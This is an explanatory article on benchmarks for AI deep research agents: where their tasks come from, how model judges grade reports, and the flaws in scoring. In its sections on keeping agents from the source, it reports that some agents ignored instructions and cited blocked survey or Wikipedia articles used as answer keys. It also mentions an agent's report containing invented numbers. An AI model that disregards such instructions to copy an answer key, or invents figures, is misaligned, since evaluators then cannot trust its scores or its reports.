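# Benchmarks for deep research agents: tasks taken from documents, written by experts or drawn from real users' queries

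## What these benchmarks test and where their tasks come from

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps and then write an answer or a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Each agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose the searches, read the results and write the output. A benchmark for these agents is a set of research tasks plus a method for scoring the results, so that people can compare agents. Benchmark builders take tasks from existing documents, commission them from experts or draw them from real users' requests.

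One such request is "pharma cold chain transport comparison - reliability without electricity, temp monitoring, maintenance, cost per dose". It appears in *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and began as a query to Perplexity's agent, which a language model then tidied and stripped of personal details. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides an agent's work into four parts: planning the queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. For the cold-chain request, an agent would first break the question into smaller ones: which refrigerated containers and vehicles are on the market, how long each holds its temperature without power, who repairs them and what a delivered dose costs. It would search for each point and open the promising pages. It would store its findings in a working memory and search again if it noticed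 a gap, such as a maker that publishes prices but no failure rates. Finally, it would write a comparison with a source for each figure.

Reports like that are hard to grade. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to their length and variety, the many different answers that are acceptable, and their frequent dependence on sources that change. It puts the output at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that reports from Google's agent contained an average of 111 citations supported by the cited page. Two competent reports on the cold chain could recommend different equipment, one for trucks on a main road and one for clinics off the grid, and neither would be wrong. Du and colleagues think it almost impossible to establish a definitive right answer for requests of this kind.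 *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cited page may also have changed or disappeared since somebody stored the copy that the agent read.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

Closed tasks avoid most of this trouble because they have a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. One example is to find the number of accounts held by international masters and grandmasters that chess.com reported closing in 2024. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from Deep Research Bench, which is a different benchmark from DeepResearch Bench. Two others have similar names, DRBench and DR. Bench. An open-ended task, such as the cold-chain comparison, requires a report and has many acceptable answers.

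Researchers define success differently for closed and open-ended tasks. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses four closed benchmarks and one open-ended one. On the closed benchmarks, a run succeeds if its answer matches the stored answer, allowing for aliases and differences in formatting. For open-ended research, the paper finds no common rule and uses the scoring from DeepResearch Bench. Open-ended tasks are also harder to write, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*. A writer can make a closed question harder by adding more lookups that lead to the answer. An open-ended question also needs a sensible scope, because the agent has no clear target if the scope is too broad and the task becomes a checklist if it is too narrow.

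Some benchmarks combine features of closed and open-ended tasks. LiveDRBench, introduced in *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks and scores the key claims an agent finds, not the prose of its report. Its measure, F1, falls both when an agent misses claims and when it adds wrong ones. Agents' scores on the various kinds of task ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. DRACO is presented as open-ended but has a category of needle-in-a-haystack tasks. One is to find out who designed three treehouses at Longwood Gardens in 2008. That question is closed, but the task also requires a source from the time that describes the design and construction, and tasks in this category have about 30 grading criteria each.

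### Three origins, and some mixtures

A person or a program builds a document-derived task backwards from an existing text. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) takes a recent paper from the preprint server arXiv, gives the agent the abstract and has it write the related-work section. *DRBench Pro* (2026) starts from Wikipedia, and *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) from reports by experts. LiveDRBench inverts existing reasoning problems, a method that *DeepFact* (2026) lists among the ways of keeping a benchmark fresh.

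An expert-written task is one that a commissioned specialist wrote for the benchmark, though researchers define "expert" differently. Du and colleagues invited people with doctorates and senior practitioners with more than five years in their field. Sharma and colleagues required a strong background in science or engineering and a talent for designing tasks, but not expertise in the task's subject.

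A live query is a request that a real user made to a working system, even if someone later rewrote it. DRACO's tasks began as requests to Perplexity's deep research agent. Ning and colleagues use logged Bing queries that led users to look at several pages.

Many benchmarks mix these origins. In DeepResearch Bench, real users' queries determined only how many tasks each subject got. Du and colleagues sorted 44,019 queries by subject to set those numbers, and experts wrote every task. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set its subject mix in the same way from 5,842 queries. Experts then turned each of 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard short-answer questions, into a request for a report. *MiroEval* (2026) has 65 queries that follow patterns in real users' requests and 35 that a program generated from web trends. The requests in *LifeSearch* (2026) come from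 hired crowd workers, who are neither specialists nor users with a need of their own. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) generates its tasks automatically, so they fit none of the three origins.

### Origin and grading are separate choices

A grader may compare an agent's report with a reference report, written by a person or a model, or score it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to one task. For a question about the American market for business AI services, one criterion in the rubric from Wang, Ming and colleagues is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. The grader is nearly always a language model, called a model judge, because human graders cost too much to use at scale.

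The source of a benchmark's tasks does not determine the standard used to grade answers. DeepResearchGym takes its questions from users, and a model grades the answers against a standard drawn from the pages those users clicked on. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, experts wrote the tasks, but the judge model writes the criteria and Google's agent wrote the reference reports. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria, which, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), were extracted automatically from articles by experts, revised manually and reviewed by experts for more than 400 hours.

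| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Origin of the yardstick | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-Bench, Patel and colleagues | New arXiv papers | Mainly each paper's own related-work section | Model judge, plus citation counts |
| DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues | Articles by experts | Criteria extracted from those articles, then revised by experts | Model judge |
| LiveDRBench, Java and colleagues | Existing reasoning problems | Key claims | Model judge |
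| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | Experts | Criteria and reference reports, both by models | Model judge |
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | Experts | Rubrics by experts | Model judge |
| LiveResearchBench, Wang, Ming and colleagues | Experts, after a survey of users | Checklists by a model, checked by experts | Two model judges |
| DEER, Han and colleagues | Exam questions rewritten by experts | One fixed rubric and notes on each task, both by experts | Model judge, plus automatic checks of claims |
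| DeepResearchGym, Ning and colleagues | Bing users | Key points from the pages users clicked | Model judge |
| DRACO, Zhong and colleagues | Perplexity users | Rubrics by experts with a model's help | Model judge |
| *DeepResearchEval* | A model | Criteria by a model, no reference report | Model judge, plus fact-checking |

The last column hardly varies. Experts wrote or rewrote the tasks in four of the ten benchmarks, and each of those four grades answers against a different standard. Some combinations of task source and grading standard are easier to produce than others. A document used to write a question also contains an answer to it, so benchmark builders tend to use the document for both. A user's query comes without an answer, so someone has to create one.

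Confusing the two choices leads people to misread scores. Sharma and colleagues report that the best agent on their benchmark, Google's, earned 67.7% of the available points. They note that leading systems score below 50% on DeepResearch Bench and suggest that this consistency points to fundamental limits in how the agents work. Experts wrote the tasks for both benchmarks, but DeepResearch Bench divides the agent's score by the sum of that score and the reference report's, so a report as good as the reference gets 50%. Google's agent got 48.9%, which means that it nearly matched a reference written by Google's own product, not that it failed half of what the experts wanted.

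### Three uses of the word "live"

The word "live" is similarly confusing, because authors use it to describe where the agent searches, how often new tasks arrive, or who asked the questions.

In LiveResearchBench, agents search the live web as it stands on the day of the test, and some tasks contain a date placeholder that the evaluators fill in when they run it. Hired experts wrote the 100 questions, although the subtitle describes the benchmark as "user-centric" and "in the wild". Users contributed through an earlier survey, which Wang, Ming and colleagues used to find out which subjects and kinds of task mattered.

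DeepScholar-Bench also sends agents to the live web, but "live" there refers mainly to the supply of new tasks. Patel and colleagues planned to release a new set every month, drawn from recent papers. Their June 2025 set has 63 queries and their November 2025 set has 200. None of these queries came from users, although Sharma and colleagues describe the benchmark as using "live queries from arXiv papers". *DeepFact* distinguishes three ways of updating a benchmark: adding questions that current models get wrong, updating questions as the world changes, and continually revising the answer key, which is its own approach.

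DRACO uses real users' queries, but Zhong and colleagues describe the benchmark as static, though they could rerun the process that produced it. DeepResearchGym also uses queries that real people typed, but its agents search a fixed collection of stored web pages, with one version from 2022 and another from late 2024.

### How two papers sort the field, and where they disagree

In November 2025, Sharma and colleagues divided earlier benchmarks into derived ones, which take their tasks from existing material, and expert-curated ones. They have no separate group for benchmarks based on users' queries. Their comparison table marks DeepResearchGym as not expert-curated, but their discussion of the two groups doesn't mention it.

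In February 2026 Zhong and colleagues classified open-ended benchmarks by four yes-or-no questions: whether the tasks come from use of a working product, whether humans wrote them, whether the benchmark extends beyond specialist fields, and whether experts designed the rubrics. In their table, only DRACO meets the first criterion. They limit this claim to widely available deep research systems, which excludes search engines such as Bing. The table does not include DeepResearchGym.

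The two tables contradict each other in several places, most clearly on LiveResearchBench. Sharma and colleagues list its rubrics as not human-authored, while Zhong and colleagues list them as expert-designed. The account by Wang, Ming and colleagues explains the disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the checklists, and several groups of human experts then accepted, rejected or amended the items. Sharma and colleagues therefore classify the rubrics by who drafted them, while Zhong and colleagues use the looser test of who approved them. Sharma and colleagues are stricter because they suspect that a reviewer who starts from a model's draft stays anchored to it. DRACO's rubrics would also have difficulty meeting their standard, because experts drafted each one over at least six turns of conversation with a model.

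The tables also differ on subject range. Sharma and colleagues mark DeepResearch Bench as not covering non-technical subjects, while Zhong and colleagues class it as general. Its 22 subject fields include transportation, which supports Zhong and colleagues' classification. The 2025 table marks ReportBench, which uses published survey articles as its standard, as covering non-technical subjects but not as open-ended. The 2026 table classes it as specialised and open-ended. Sharma and colleagues call DeepScholar-Bench's tasks "derived" and Zhong and colleagues call them "synthetic", though both are referring to the same papers.

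A newer scheme, from Wang, Chen and colleagues in August 2026, comes closer to separating where tasks come from and how answers are graded. In their "manual" benchmarks, experts write both queries and rubrics. Their "semi-automatic" group includes benchmarks with human queries and machine-made grading standards, such as DeepResearch Bench, and benchmarks whose builders derived both queries and rubrics from human documents, such as DeepResearch Bench II. (Zhong and colleagues list DeepResearch Bench II as human-authored.) Their "fully automatic" group includes two benchmarks, AgentDisCo and QUEST, whose tasks were developed from users' browsing or trending queries. Authors also choose the columns of such tables to show what their own work adds. In the tables by Zhong and colleagues and by Wang, Chen and colleagues, each team's own benchmark is the only one ticked on every criterion.

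## Deriving tasks from existing documents

To derive a task from a document, a benchmark builder picks a source text, writes a question that it answers, lists what a good answer must contain, and tries to keep the agent from simply finding the text. This last step is rarely needed for questions from experts or users, because usually no single page contains the whole answer.

### Starting from a fact

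The simplest case is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 closed questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Its writers started with a fact and built a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify", according to InfoQ (2025). They usually combined several characteristics, each shared by many things. For example, a writer might describe a football match only by the referee's nationality, the number of bookings and the minute of the last substitution. Anyone who has the right match can quickly confirm these details, but entering them into a search engine is unlikely to find it.

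The trainers then confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1 and an early version of its deep research agent all got each question wrong, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. Those OpenAI models score low partly because the trainers kept only questions the models got wrong. Showing that the stored answer fits every clue also doesn't rule out other answers that fit. Because running the whole set is expensive, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cut it to 120 questions, half for development and half for validation, so that academic labs could afford it.

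LiveDRBench applies the same method, which Java and colleagues call problem inversion, to existing datasets. The agent is given a list of properties, such as a direct band gap of 3.37 electronvolts and an exciton binding energy of 60 millielectronvolts, and must find which materials have them all. An ordinary question would name a paper and require the properties of the material it describes, which takes one lookup. The tasks fall into eight categories. Twenty tasks require complete lists, such as animated films that aren't anime, last between 80 and 85 minutes and have a Tomatometer rating of at least 95%. Another 17 involve checking whether somebody has already published a given research idea, and seven concern flight incidents.

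Java and colleagues store each answer as a list of claims, with sub-claims that support them. In one of the flight tasks, the agent has to identify an airliner that made an unusually high number of failed landing approaches and give the time, runway and landing aids for each attempt. The incident is the claim and the details are sub-claims. A claim scores zero if it is wrong or if all its sub-claims are wrong, so an agent that guesses the right flight but gets every detail wrong scores zero. They let agents search the whole web, and they point out that a question's difficulty depends on what has been published there. For example, finding every Oscar-winning film adapted from a book by a woman would no longer require research if somebody published the list.

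### Starting from a published review

For open-ended tasks, builders need a source text that is itself research. For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used survey papers from arXiv. They took papers submitted since the start of 2020 and kept those with "survey" or "review" in the title and a note that a journal or conference had accepted them. They then had GPT-4o discard papers that were not literature surveys, many of which were about astronomy. Finally, they extracted the references cited in each paper's main text from its source files. This left 678 surveys.

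A language model read each survey, with its publication date, and wrote three versions of a query "whose ideal answer is precisely that paper": a single sentence naming the field, a paragraph that adds the subtopics and methods, and a detailed request that might also specify journals, languages or institutions. Because the surveys leaned towards arXiv's specialities, Li, Zeng and colleagues cut the set to 100 to balance the subjects, and picked one of the three versions at random for each. The survey's reference list is the answer key. Precision is the share of an agent's references that appear in the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent found. Separate checks test whether the cited pages support the agent's statements and whether its uncited statements are true.

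DeepResearch Bench II takes much more from each source. Li, Du and colleagues began with the tasks in the original DeepResearch Bench and looked for open-access expert reports on the same or similar questions. They kept a report only if its licence allowed adaptation, if writing it had required gathering extensive public information and real synthesis, and if its findings didn't depend on laboratory experiments or heavy data mining. The 132 reports they kept include reviews of the magnetic compass of birds, algorithms for scheduling cloud software and the story elements of isekai manga. Each report became one task, and half the tasks are in English and half in Chinese.

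They produced the 9,430 yes/no criteria in four steps. First, a language model read the article and wrote a task with 50 to 200 criteria. If there were too many criteria, the model was instructed to narrow the task rather than drop some of them. Each criterion had to check one fact or inference and state the answer. "Gives reasons for talent outflow from small cities" is therefore too vague, and an acceptable version would state that a key reason is a mismatch between people and the jobs available. With the answer stated, a judge model can check a report against it even if the model has no knowledge of the subject.

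In the second step, a self-check, Li, Du and colleagues graded the source article against its own criteria with the program that would later grade the agents. If the article passed fewer than 90% of the criteria for factual recall or for analysis, they assumed that the model had invented some criteria and made it start again. In the third step, annotators removed redundant and illogical criteria and reworded ambiguous ones. Finally, specialists in each field reviewed the result. They looked especially for criteria that agreed with the article but weren't needed to answer the task, which the self-check can't detect. Their 400-odd hours of work averaged about three hours per task, or two and a half minutes per criterion.

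The average task has 53 criteria for factual recall, 13 for analysis and 6 for presentation. Since every criterion counts equally, recall makes up about three quarters of a typical score.

### One example from source to criteria

Li, Du and colleagues gave the extraction model two finished examples to imitate. One starts from *A History of Museology* by Bruno Brulon Soares and concerns the Dutch museum theorist Peter van Mensch. The prompt asks the agent to outline van Mensch's life, summarise his theories, analyse his role in the international museum community, assess his influence and provide a complete list of his major works in chronological order. It sets out four sections for the answer. The agent sees only this prompt. The criteria come from the book:

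| What the criteria check | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life and career | 12 | He became a senior lecturer in 1982 |
| Theories and terms | 17 | He used "musealia" for museum objects |
| Publications | 38 | "Museologists in a train to Helsinki" (1987) |
| Analysis | 19 | Why he counts as a "second-generation museologist" |
| Presentation | 3 | The answer has the four sections |

Most of the criteria on van Mensch's career would suit any good answer. For example, a biography is worse if it omits his presidency of the international committee for museology from 1989 to 1993. But the criteria on his publications, which account for 38 of the 89 points, stop in 2004, seven years before he retired, and the last one carries the remark "ends here as in the original". An agent would gain nothing by listing a later book. If it listed only his ten most influential works, as a sensible reader of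 "major works" might, it would lose 28 points. His doctoral thesis counts twice, under his career and under his publications. One presentation criterion requires the list to cover every work in the rubric, which the agent can't see.

This example shows the extraction model what to produce, and the book it comes from isn't among the 132 sources of the finished benchmark. The other example comes from a source that is in the benchmark, a review of sensing circuits for memory chips. The prompt derived from the review names 13 circuit designs and the five columns of a comparison table. Thirteen of the criteria check whether the agent has filled in each row as the article does, including the number of transistors. The later human revision may have loosened this requirement, but the instructions to the extraction model describe the agent's goal as content "as similar as possible to the human article".

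### Keeping the agent away from the source

An agent that finds the source article can copy the answer. BrowseComp's trainers worded their questions to make this harder, and ran five searches to check that the answer was not easy to find. A survey is easier to find because any fair description of its subject also works as a search query. Li, Zeng and colleagues put a cut-off date in each ReportBench prompt, partly to stop agents from retrieving the survey itself. Some agents ignored the date and retrieved the survey, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it.

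DeepResearch Bench II also relies on an instruction in the prompt, which lists the blocked articles. The judge gives each criterion a 1 if the report satisfies it without citing a blocked article, a 0 if the report doesn't mention the point, and a -1 if the report makes the point but the supporting sentence cites a blocked article. Li, Du and colleagues exclude the -1 cases from the score and count them separately as leakage. Leakage averaged 3.64% over eight agents. It was 13.2% for Alibaba's Qwen and below 5% for each of the others.

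Agents obeyed a similar ban less well when the source was Wikipedia. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to write encyclopedia articles without using Wikipedia. Even so, 33.77% of the statements in Perplexity's articles cited the Wikipedia page used as the answer key, as did 23.35% of those in articles by Google's Gemini 3 agent. Both agents had leakage below 2% on DeepResearch Bench II. The two benchmarks count leakage differently, but a Wikipedia page is also far more prominent in search results than a journal article. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed these statements before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts each article covered.

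All these figures depend on what the agent cites. An agent gets full marks if it reads the blocked article and then cites one of the article's sources, or if it finds a copy on another site. A ban in the prompt also reveals which document to look for. Li, Du and colleagues consider it a second-best solution and used it because outsiders can't control the search tools of commercial agents. They recommend that developers who test their own agents block the articles in the search tool instead.

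The source's licence can also limit who uses a benchmark. According to the project's code repository, two of the 132 articles have licences that forbid commercial use. This may be why the leaderboard run by the company Mercor has only 130 tasks, with 9,287 criteria.

### Sources that keep growing

A fixed set of articles becomes outdated, and new models may train on it, so some benchmark builders draw on sources that keep producing new texts. DeepScholar-Bench uses new arXiv papers, which Patel and colleagues select with a program. The program keeps only first versions, since an earlier version of a paper might already be in a model's training data. Each paper must also have a note that a conference has accepted it, a section headed "Related Work" and a well-formatted bibliography file. For the June 2025 set, the researchers took papers from April onwards, because the main open model they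 were testing, made by Meta, came out on April 5. They also dropped related-work sections of more than 1,000 words to save money.

Each paper's own section then supplies most of the answer key. A model breaks the section into essential facts, called nuggets, and the score is the share of nuggets that appear in the agent's text. A judge model also compares how the two texts are organised, seeing them in both orders because judges tend to favour one position. Patel and colleagues treat references more carefully than ReportBench does. They describe the author's list as only one reasonable set, so coverage counts only the references that the author could not have omitted or replaced. The human sections cite 23 works on average.

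Wang, Xu and colleagues use Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which editors have reviewed against criteria such as neutrality, broad coverage and verifiable sources. The researchers took the 304 Good Articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, ranked them by number of references and depth of structure, and kept 100. A judge model compares each agent's article with Wikipedia's on 39 points of style, balance and coverage, and must pick the better article on each. Another model checks how many of Wikipedia's facts the agent's article contains. For the article about parasitic ants, every agent gave the general definitions, but none found precise figures such as gene counts. A statement that contradicts Wikipedia scores zero, the same as an omission, even if Wikipedia is wrong or out of date.

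*DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more unusual source: transcripts of more than 200 public recordings of academic seminars in 12 disciplines. A model searched the transcripts for research ideas that met at least two of four criteria: novelty, room for exploration, difficulty and verifiability. A second model combined these ideas into tasks, such as finding gaps in a literature or designing an experiment. This produced more than 10,000 tasks, or about 50 per seminar.

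A third model filtered the tasks by comparing them in pairs and updating each one's Elo rating, a system used to rank chess players. Every task started at 1,200 points. With the example settings of two rounds and an update factor of 32, a task could gain or lose at most about 32 points. This can separate tasks that won both comparisons from those that lost both, but it can't rank 10,000 tasks finely.

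DeepResearch Arena also departs from the usual practice of taking the answer key from the source, because a seminar that raises an open question doesn't contain the answer. Wan and colleagues instead take key points from the web pages that the agent's report cites, and check how many the report covers, contradicts or omits. A model that has read only the task writes a separate checklist. The key points can show whether a report is faithful to its sources, but if the agent chose poor sources, its report is graded against key points from those same sources.

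*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from the web. The examiner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, takes a topic from Google Trends, searches for it and picks a page with many outgoing links. A program follows the links and builds a tree of pages. The examiner then writes a question that requires both depth (a chain of steps down the tree) and width (facts from several neighbouring pages). One example asks which 1989 handheld console was designed by the creator of the Game & Watch series, and how its battery compares with those of its competitors. The examiner may not mention the title of any source page. It also writes two checklists from the pages, one to check whether an answer identifies the right thing and one to check whether its details are complete.

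Two agents answer each question, and the examiner compares their answers. If both do well, the next question is deeper and wider. If both fail, the examiner moves back up the tree. If one wins narrowly, the next question targets the loser's weakness in reasoning or coverage. The match ends when one agent wins decisively or builds a large enough lead, or after a maximum number of rounds. Two human experts checked 64 rounds and judged 90.6% of the questions valid and 89.1% of the checklists factually correct. In normal use, no human reviews the checklists.

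### What a correlation over six agents can show

Gao and colleagues' main evidence for DR-Arena is that it ranked six search-enabled models in nearly the same order as Search Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. The only difference was that DR-Arena put Perplexity's model fifth and Anthropic's sixth, while the voters put them the other way round.

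A random ranking of the six models would agree with the voters this closely only once in 120 attempts, because only six of the 720 possible orders do. This is good evidence that DR-Arena measures something related to what voters like.

It is much weaker evidence about how closely the two agree, because the voters barely distinguished most of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Search led with 1,201 Elo points, and the other five scored between 1,125 and 1,142. With a gap of 17 points, the second model should win about 52% of votes against the sixth. A slightly different sample of voters could easily have reordered those five. If their order had been reversed, the correlation with the same DR-Arena ranking would have been -0.09. DR-Arena put 112 points between the models that the voters ranked second and sixth. This is partly why the Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the gaps, is only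 0.74.

Gao and colleagues also report lower correlations for six other benchmarks, including 0.76 for BrowseComp and 0.40 for DeepResearch Bench, but each is based on four to six models. With four models, moving one by two places is enough to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.40. Their test of the checklists is similarly limited. The correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when the examiner judged without them, but among six models that is a shift of only a place or two. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the answer keys taken from web pages improved the grading.

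They explain the one disagreement by suggesting that voters overlooked invented numbers in the answers from Anthropic's model because it writes well. That may be true, but voters who miss invented numbers are a poor standard for checking whether a benchmark measures factual research.

### Do these tasks reward copying one author?

The main objection to document-derived tasks is that they reward an agent for making the same choices as the source's author. Wang, Chen and colleagues state that the grading of any open-ended task mustn't consist solely of matching "one gold answer or procedure".

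The objection hardly applies to closed tasks, such as finding a material's band gap, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. It is much stronger against ReportBench, where the surveys cite 153 works on average. Reports from OpenAI's agent cited about ten. Their recall was 3.3%, and would have been only around 6% even if all ten had been in the survey. Li, Zeng and colleagues accept that recall should be a secondary signal, since many of a survey's references support the same point. Precision has a similar problem, because a relevant paper missing from the survey counts as an error. Han and colleagues add that ReportBench and DeepScholar-Bench mostly test which literature an agent chooses and how well its citations are supported, which is only part of what makes a report good.

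The objection affects how to interpret scores on DeepResearch Bench II. Li, Du and colleagues found that no agent in their tests met half the criteria, which they describe as a substantial gap between agents and human experts. (The best score on Mercor's leaderboard is now 56.1%.) But the human article passes at least 90% of the recall and analysis criteria because the self-check requires it to. A different expert, given the same prompt and the same web, would also miss some of the first expert's facts, and the agents' scores don't show how many. A fair comparison would grade a second expert's report. A simpler version could use two reviews of AI in portfolio management that are already in the set. Grading each against the other's criteria would give a rough idea of how far two experts agree, after allowing for differences in scope.

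Defenders of the method may reply that it can be cheap, checkable and renewable. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as having 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with criteria drawn partly from survey articles. Commissioning experts to write that many would be too expensive. Anyone who doubts a criterion in an answer key can look it up in the source, and DeepScholar-Bench can produce a new set of tasks whenever researchers publish new papers.

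None of these benchmarks has all of these advantages, though. DeepResearch Bench II has the most thoroughly checked criteria of the group, but the checking took considerable effort. DeepResearch Arena produces thousands of tasks, but its source material provides no answer key. Renewal can be slow when it depends on Wikipedia's editors, who approved only 304 suitable new articles in nine months, and Wang, Xu and colleagues expect their benchmark to stay in the hundreds. DR-Arena can renew its tasks at any time, but its answer key depends on a handful of linked pages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalise agents that use different and possibly more reliable sources, or that reach a good answer by an unexpected route.

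Some builders have tried to make the answer key depend less on one author. The labels in DeepScholar-Bench do this for references. ResearchQA adds criteria from a model's general knowledge to those from surveys, but averages only 7.5 criteria per question. DRBench Pro takes its criteria from a tree of related Wikipedia topics instead of a single article, and scores breadth across the main branches separately from depth along them. However, it has 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 300 specific points per report, and a good report may have reasons to leave many of them out.

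The van Mensch example suggests that, before using a criterion, benchmark builders could ask a specialist who hasn't read the source whether a good answer could omit it. The specialist would probably say that a good answer needs to mention van Mensch's presidency of the museum committee but could leave out "Museologists in a train to Helsinki".

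## Commissioning experts to write tasks

In an expert-written task, a specialist decides what is worth asking and often what a good answer needs. The agent has no source article to find and no single author's choices to match. The benchmark's builders recruit the specialists, explain what kind of question they want and collect drafts. Someone else then reviews each draft and approves it, sends it back or rejects it. Most expert-written benchmarks follow these steps, but they divide the work differently, which affects how clear the tasks are and how much they cost.

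### Three ways to divide the work

For DeepResearch Bench, the specialists only proposed tasks, and Du and colleagues chose which to keep. They wanted tasks hard enough to show the limits of what agents can do. They checked that every proposal was clear, complex enough and required deep research, and kept 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English.

Tasks that satisfy the people who commissioned them can still be vague. Wang, Ming and colleagues complain that the tasks in DeepResearch Bench often omit the intended audience, format or scope. Two agents, or the same agent on two runs, may then interpret a task differently, in which case comparing their scores is of little use.

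Sharma and colleagues had three people work on each of their 101 prompts. The first wrote a prompt together with its rubric. The second criticised both and worked with the first until they agreed on a version. The third reviewed the result independently and made the final changes. Writing the rubric with the prompt helps to catch vague questions, because a writer who struggles to list what a good answer needs has probably asked one. The ideas came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions, so some of the prompts reflect real people's needs. The finished prompts are 13 to 315 words long, with a median of 68.

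Wang, Ming and colleagues hired experts to draft questions that fit the results of the user survey. Specialists often don't notice what they have left unsaid, so the researchers had OpenAI's and Google's agents generate clarifying questions about each draft. The experts used these to settle the scope and rewrite the draft.

Annotators then rated every question, a separate group reviewed their ratings, and a sample of the results was checked for systematic problems. Another group of experts settled the remaining conflicts. The annotators' guidelines include an example of an acceptable question, about the size and growth of the American market for electric vehicles in 2025 and how four named makers compare. They also include a poor one: "How has LLM technology evolved and what are the current trends?" The question sets no period, doesn't define the technology and gives no indication of who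 wants the answer.

The finished tasks are very specific. One, about exercise for adults who train for less than 150 minutes a week, names three kinds of training programme, gives the unit for measuring oxygen uptake, limits the research to 2018–2025 and lists the differences between patients that the report should consider.

### What other benchmarks do differently

*DR. BENCH* (2025) has 214 tasks, about twice as many as the three benchmarks above. For each question, its experts also supply at least eight criteria, links to reliable sources, five terms that a focused report should contain and five that suggest it has gone off topic. A language model examines each package for contradictions and factual errors, and a later model-based test checks that the question is difficult. People review the package in three rounds. Factual questions specify a period and a place, so that later events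 are less likely to change the answer.

For *ResearcherBench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected existing questions rather than commissioning new ones. They gathered several hundred from laboratory discussions, interviews with leading AI researchers and scientific forums. Experienced researchers and practitioners then chose 65, judging them on qualities such as clarity and verifiability. One is whether transformers, the design behind most language models, could process video and audio as efficiently as they do text. The experts also wrote the rubrics, with two researchers working on each.

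For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) commissioned 70 tasks from specialists in management consulting. Each task comes with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and reports, in which the writers planted traps. A footnote may contradict the text, or a simple average may give a plausible but wrong figure because the numbers need weighting. These traps test whether an agent notices errors in its material. Such tests are difficult to set up on the open web because the task's writer doesn't control the pages.

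### Who counts as an expert

All these benchmarks describe their tasks as the work of experts, but they mean different things by the word.

| Benchmark | Who supplied the questions | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | People with doctorates and practitioners with over five years in the field | The benchmark's own team |
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | People with a strong science or engineering background, on subjects they knew | Two more people of the same kind |
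| LiveResearchBench, Wang, Ming and colleagues | Hired experts from business and academia | Professional annotators, then other experts |
| *DR. BENCH* | Experts, each within a set domain | A language model and three rounds of human review |
| ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues | Researchers and forum users, in the course of their work | Experienced AI researchers and practitioners |
| Consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues | Specialists in management consulting | A consultant with over 15 years' experience |

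Sharma and colleagues have the loosest definition of an expert, since they didn't require writers to specialise in the subject of their prompts. That is reasonable for many of the prompts, since people don't need a qualification to know what matters when looking for a flat on a budget. It is harder to defend for the 13 prompts on historical analysis. An engineer who reads history could write an interesting question about the causes of a war without knowing which explanation historians have abandoned.

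The expertise of the people who check the tasks also matters. Wang, Ming and colleagues used professional annotators from the software company Salesforce, with advanced degrees in fields such as English literature, computer science and finance. They are better placed to judge whether a question is clear than whether the exercise question asks for the right measurements in people at risk of diabetes.

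*DeepFact* chose current PhD students to check claims because more senior academics often paid less attention to fine details in pilot tests. It also found that expertise is narrow. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic.

Benchmark builders can at least record how well each person knows each task. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark for office work, has 1,011 of these records, and in 98.9% of them the reviewer was familiar or very familiar with the work. The reviewers probably rated themselves, in which case the figure rules out obvious mismatches between reviewer and task but doesn't establish that their judgments were right.

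### What the labour costs

Sharma and colleagues report that ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each. This includes writing the rubrics, which have 2,593 criteria, and averages just over an hour per criterion. LiveResearchBench took more than 1,500 hours for 100 tasks, or about 15 hours each, with GPT-5 drafting the checklists. DeepFact paid its PhD students about $30 an hour on average. At that rate, ResearchRubrics would have cost at least $84,000, or about $830 per prompt. Experienced consultants or lawyers would charge much more.

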